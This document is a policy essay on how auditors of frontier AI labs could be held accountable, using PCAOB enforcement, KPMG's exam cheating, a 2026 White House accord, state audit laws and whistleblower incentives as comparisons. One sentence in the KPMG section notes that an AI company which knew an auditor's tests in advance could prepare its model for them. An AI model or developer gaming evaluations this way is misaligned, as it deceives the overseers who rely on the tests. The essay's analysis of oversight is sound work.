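Penalties imposed by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, rose from about $11 million in 2022 to about $20 million in 2023 and $36 million in 2024. Most of the 2024 total came from KPMG's Dutch firm, which paid $25 million because hundreds of its staff had shared answers to training exams and the firm had misled investigators about it. The PCAOB also fined the firm's former head of assurance $150,000 and barred him permanently.

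Inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had signed without enough evidence for the opinion. The share fell to 39% in 2024, when it was 20% at the four largest American firms. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The board issues only a few dozen disciplinary orders a year, so most deficient audits bring no penalty beyond a critical report.

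Inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their firms, so researchers could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that foreign auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market between 2001 and 2008, and that they had done worse audits than those that stayed. Inspections therefore seem to drive out auditors who do poor work, whereas stigma may drive out conscientious people.

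KPMG's American firm also hired people from the PCAOB and learned from them which audits the board was about to inspect, so that staff could tidy up the files first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI company that knew which tests an auditor would run could prepare its model in the same way.

### The AI auditors of 2026

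On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal controls, outside assessments and an independent board committee to review them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

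Under dates announced in December, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, by which time the companies also aim to have held the board committee's first meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for any of their work. The order is also odd, because each company hires its auditor up to a month before it has the standards that the auditor would check.

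Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a demanding auditor with no ties to it, or by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

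State laws go further, but slowly. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes what Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026.

| Rule | What it does | When | How to remove a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 | The company can end the contract |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must have yearly independent audits | From 2028 | No auditor register in the Transparency Coalition's summary |
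| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits | From 2029 | Removal from the state registry |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission recommends how to license auditors | Possible bill in 2027 | Under study |

Of the four, only California's clearly creates a way to bar auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency can investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring the case to the attorney general. Once removed, the auditor could not legally offer covered audits in California.

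The rules for auditors became looser as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The law as passed starts in 2029 and forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also includes a general ban on interests that would impair their independence. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, had opposed the bill, though the changes may have had other causes. An auditor who hopes to work at a frontier lab, where pay averages over a million dollars, has a reason to go easy on it, and the final law lets her negotiate for a job there as soon as the audit is over.

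The registry may also cover fewer audits than it appears to. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill defined a covered audit as one required by state statute. If the final law kept that definition, it would not cover the audits under the White House accord, because no statute requires them. An auditor struck off by California could then keep working for the same six companies.

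Hardly anyone could disqualify an AI auditor today. A company can decline to rehire one, but that gives auditors an incentive to please the companies they audit. If the auditor is a certified public accountant, a state accountancy board can revoke her licence, and California's law will require its board to investigate when the agency reports a violation. An accrediting body can withdraw a firm's accreditation. The PCAOB supervises audits of company accounts and has no authority over tests of AI models. Technical evaluators are likely to understand the models best, but professional bodies cannot discipline those who have neither an accountancy licence nor accreditation to revoke.

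An accountant in the same position would risk her career over one bad report, much as the anesthesiologist Mark Dershwitz did over his testimony. This is a reason to have accountants sign the reports and technical people do the tests. Desai also thinks both kinds of expertise are necessary.

Even a perfect auditor bar would deter only auditors. It influences the lab if the lab needs a clean report to get something it wants, such as permission to release a model, insurance or investors' money. Listed companies must file audited accounts, so an auditor's refusal to sign is a crisis for them. Under the accord, a frontier lab that received a damning report could keep training. Auditors are also limited by their methods. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the means of evaluating them.

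There may also be too few auditors for a state to bar any of them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four firms could audit the largest companies. When the Justice Department had a strong case against KPMG in 2005 over tax shelters, it settled for $456 million and let the firm survive, partly because it was concerned about the effects of another collapse. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model in depth, so a state that barred one might leave several labs unable to comply with its audit law.

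### Employees as a source of detection

Employees see things that a company does not show its auditors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

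The California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks has also protected some frontier lab employees from retaliation since January 2026. It covers employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no rule has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection applies only to staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so a capabilities researcher who notices something alarming has to rely on older, more general laws. It also applies only to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who took the same evidence to the ACM's ethics committee or to NeurIPS, and neither body could easily act without such evidence.

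AB 1405 also forbids registered auditors to stop their employees from blowing the whistle or to punish them for it. This protection could matter because a junior evaluator may be the first to learn that her firm has toned down a finding to keep a client.

An employee who reports her company is still worse off than if she had kept quiet, even if she is protected from dismissal, so some laws pay her for reporting. In health care, where employees can claim a share of the money recovered when they expose fraud against the government, they brought 41% of the cases to light, compared with 14% in other industries. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. California's frontier AI law offers no award and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would come to $300,000, or about three months' pay at Anthropic's average. A researcher who expected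 to lose $2 million by speaking up would need either a share of a much larger penalty or a moral reason to report.

### Who would sit on the board

All these designs need somebody to define and judge misconduct, and the labs employ the people who know most about frontier AI. Strümke and colleagues warned in 2021 that large technology companies could "support" the organisations that write professional codes and so shape their contents. They expected a mandatory licence and a unified profession to prevent this, but a licence also gives companies more reason to try to control the code.

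Sharma takes this objection more seriously than the others. She concedes that boards run by practitioners tend to keep competitors out and go easy on colleagues, and that medical boards have too little money to monitor doctors properly. She would give people from outside the profession as many seats as practising engineers, fund the board well, and perhaps leave enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. In the Fordham interview she also suggested barring members from practising while they serve. That would resolve most of the antitrust problems that North Carolina's dentists faced.

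The PCAOB goes further than any of these except the last. By law, exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified public accountants, and no member may practise or share in an accounting firm's profits while serving. An AI board could copy this rule and hire former lab researchers as staff. It would struggle to pay them, though, and KPMG's hiring from the PCAOB shows how much firms value an inspector's knowledge.

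*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a different approach, an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and it bars a few hundred people a year out of more than 600,000. It can do this because the law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join and because the SEC supervises it. A voluntary body could expel a lab, but the lab would carry on training models.

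FINRA's record also shows how much exclusion depends on a formal bar. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about half of American financial advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, but 44% of those find another job in the industry within a year. Some firms specialise in hiring them. When punishment is left to employers, an offender can stay in the industry as long as one firm is willing to hire them.

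Politicians, as well as companies, can capture a regulator. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and hand its work to the SEC, and only the Senate's procedural rules kept the measure out of the final law. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some AI evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks came to the subject through that movement. A hostile agency could decide that their beliefs impair their independence and bar them from auditing, leaving the labs with auditors who are less concerned about those risks.
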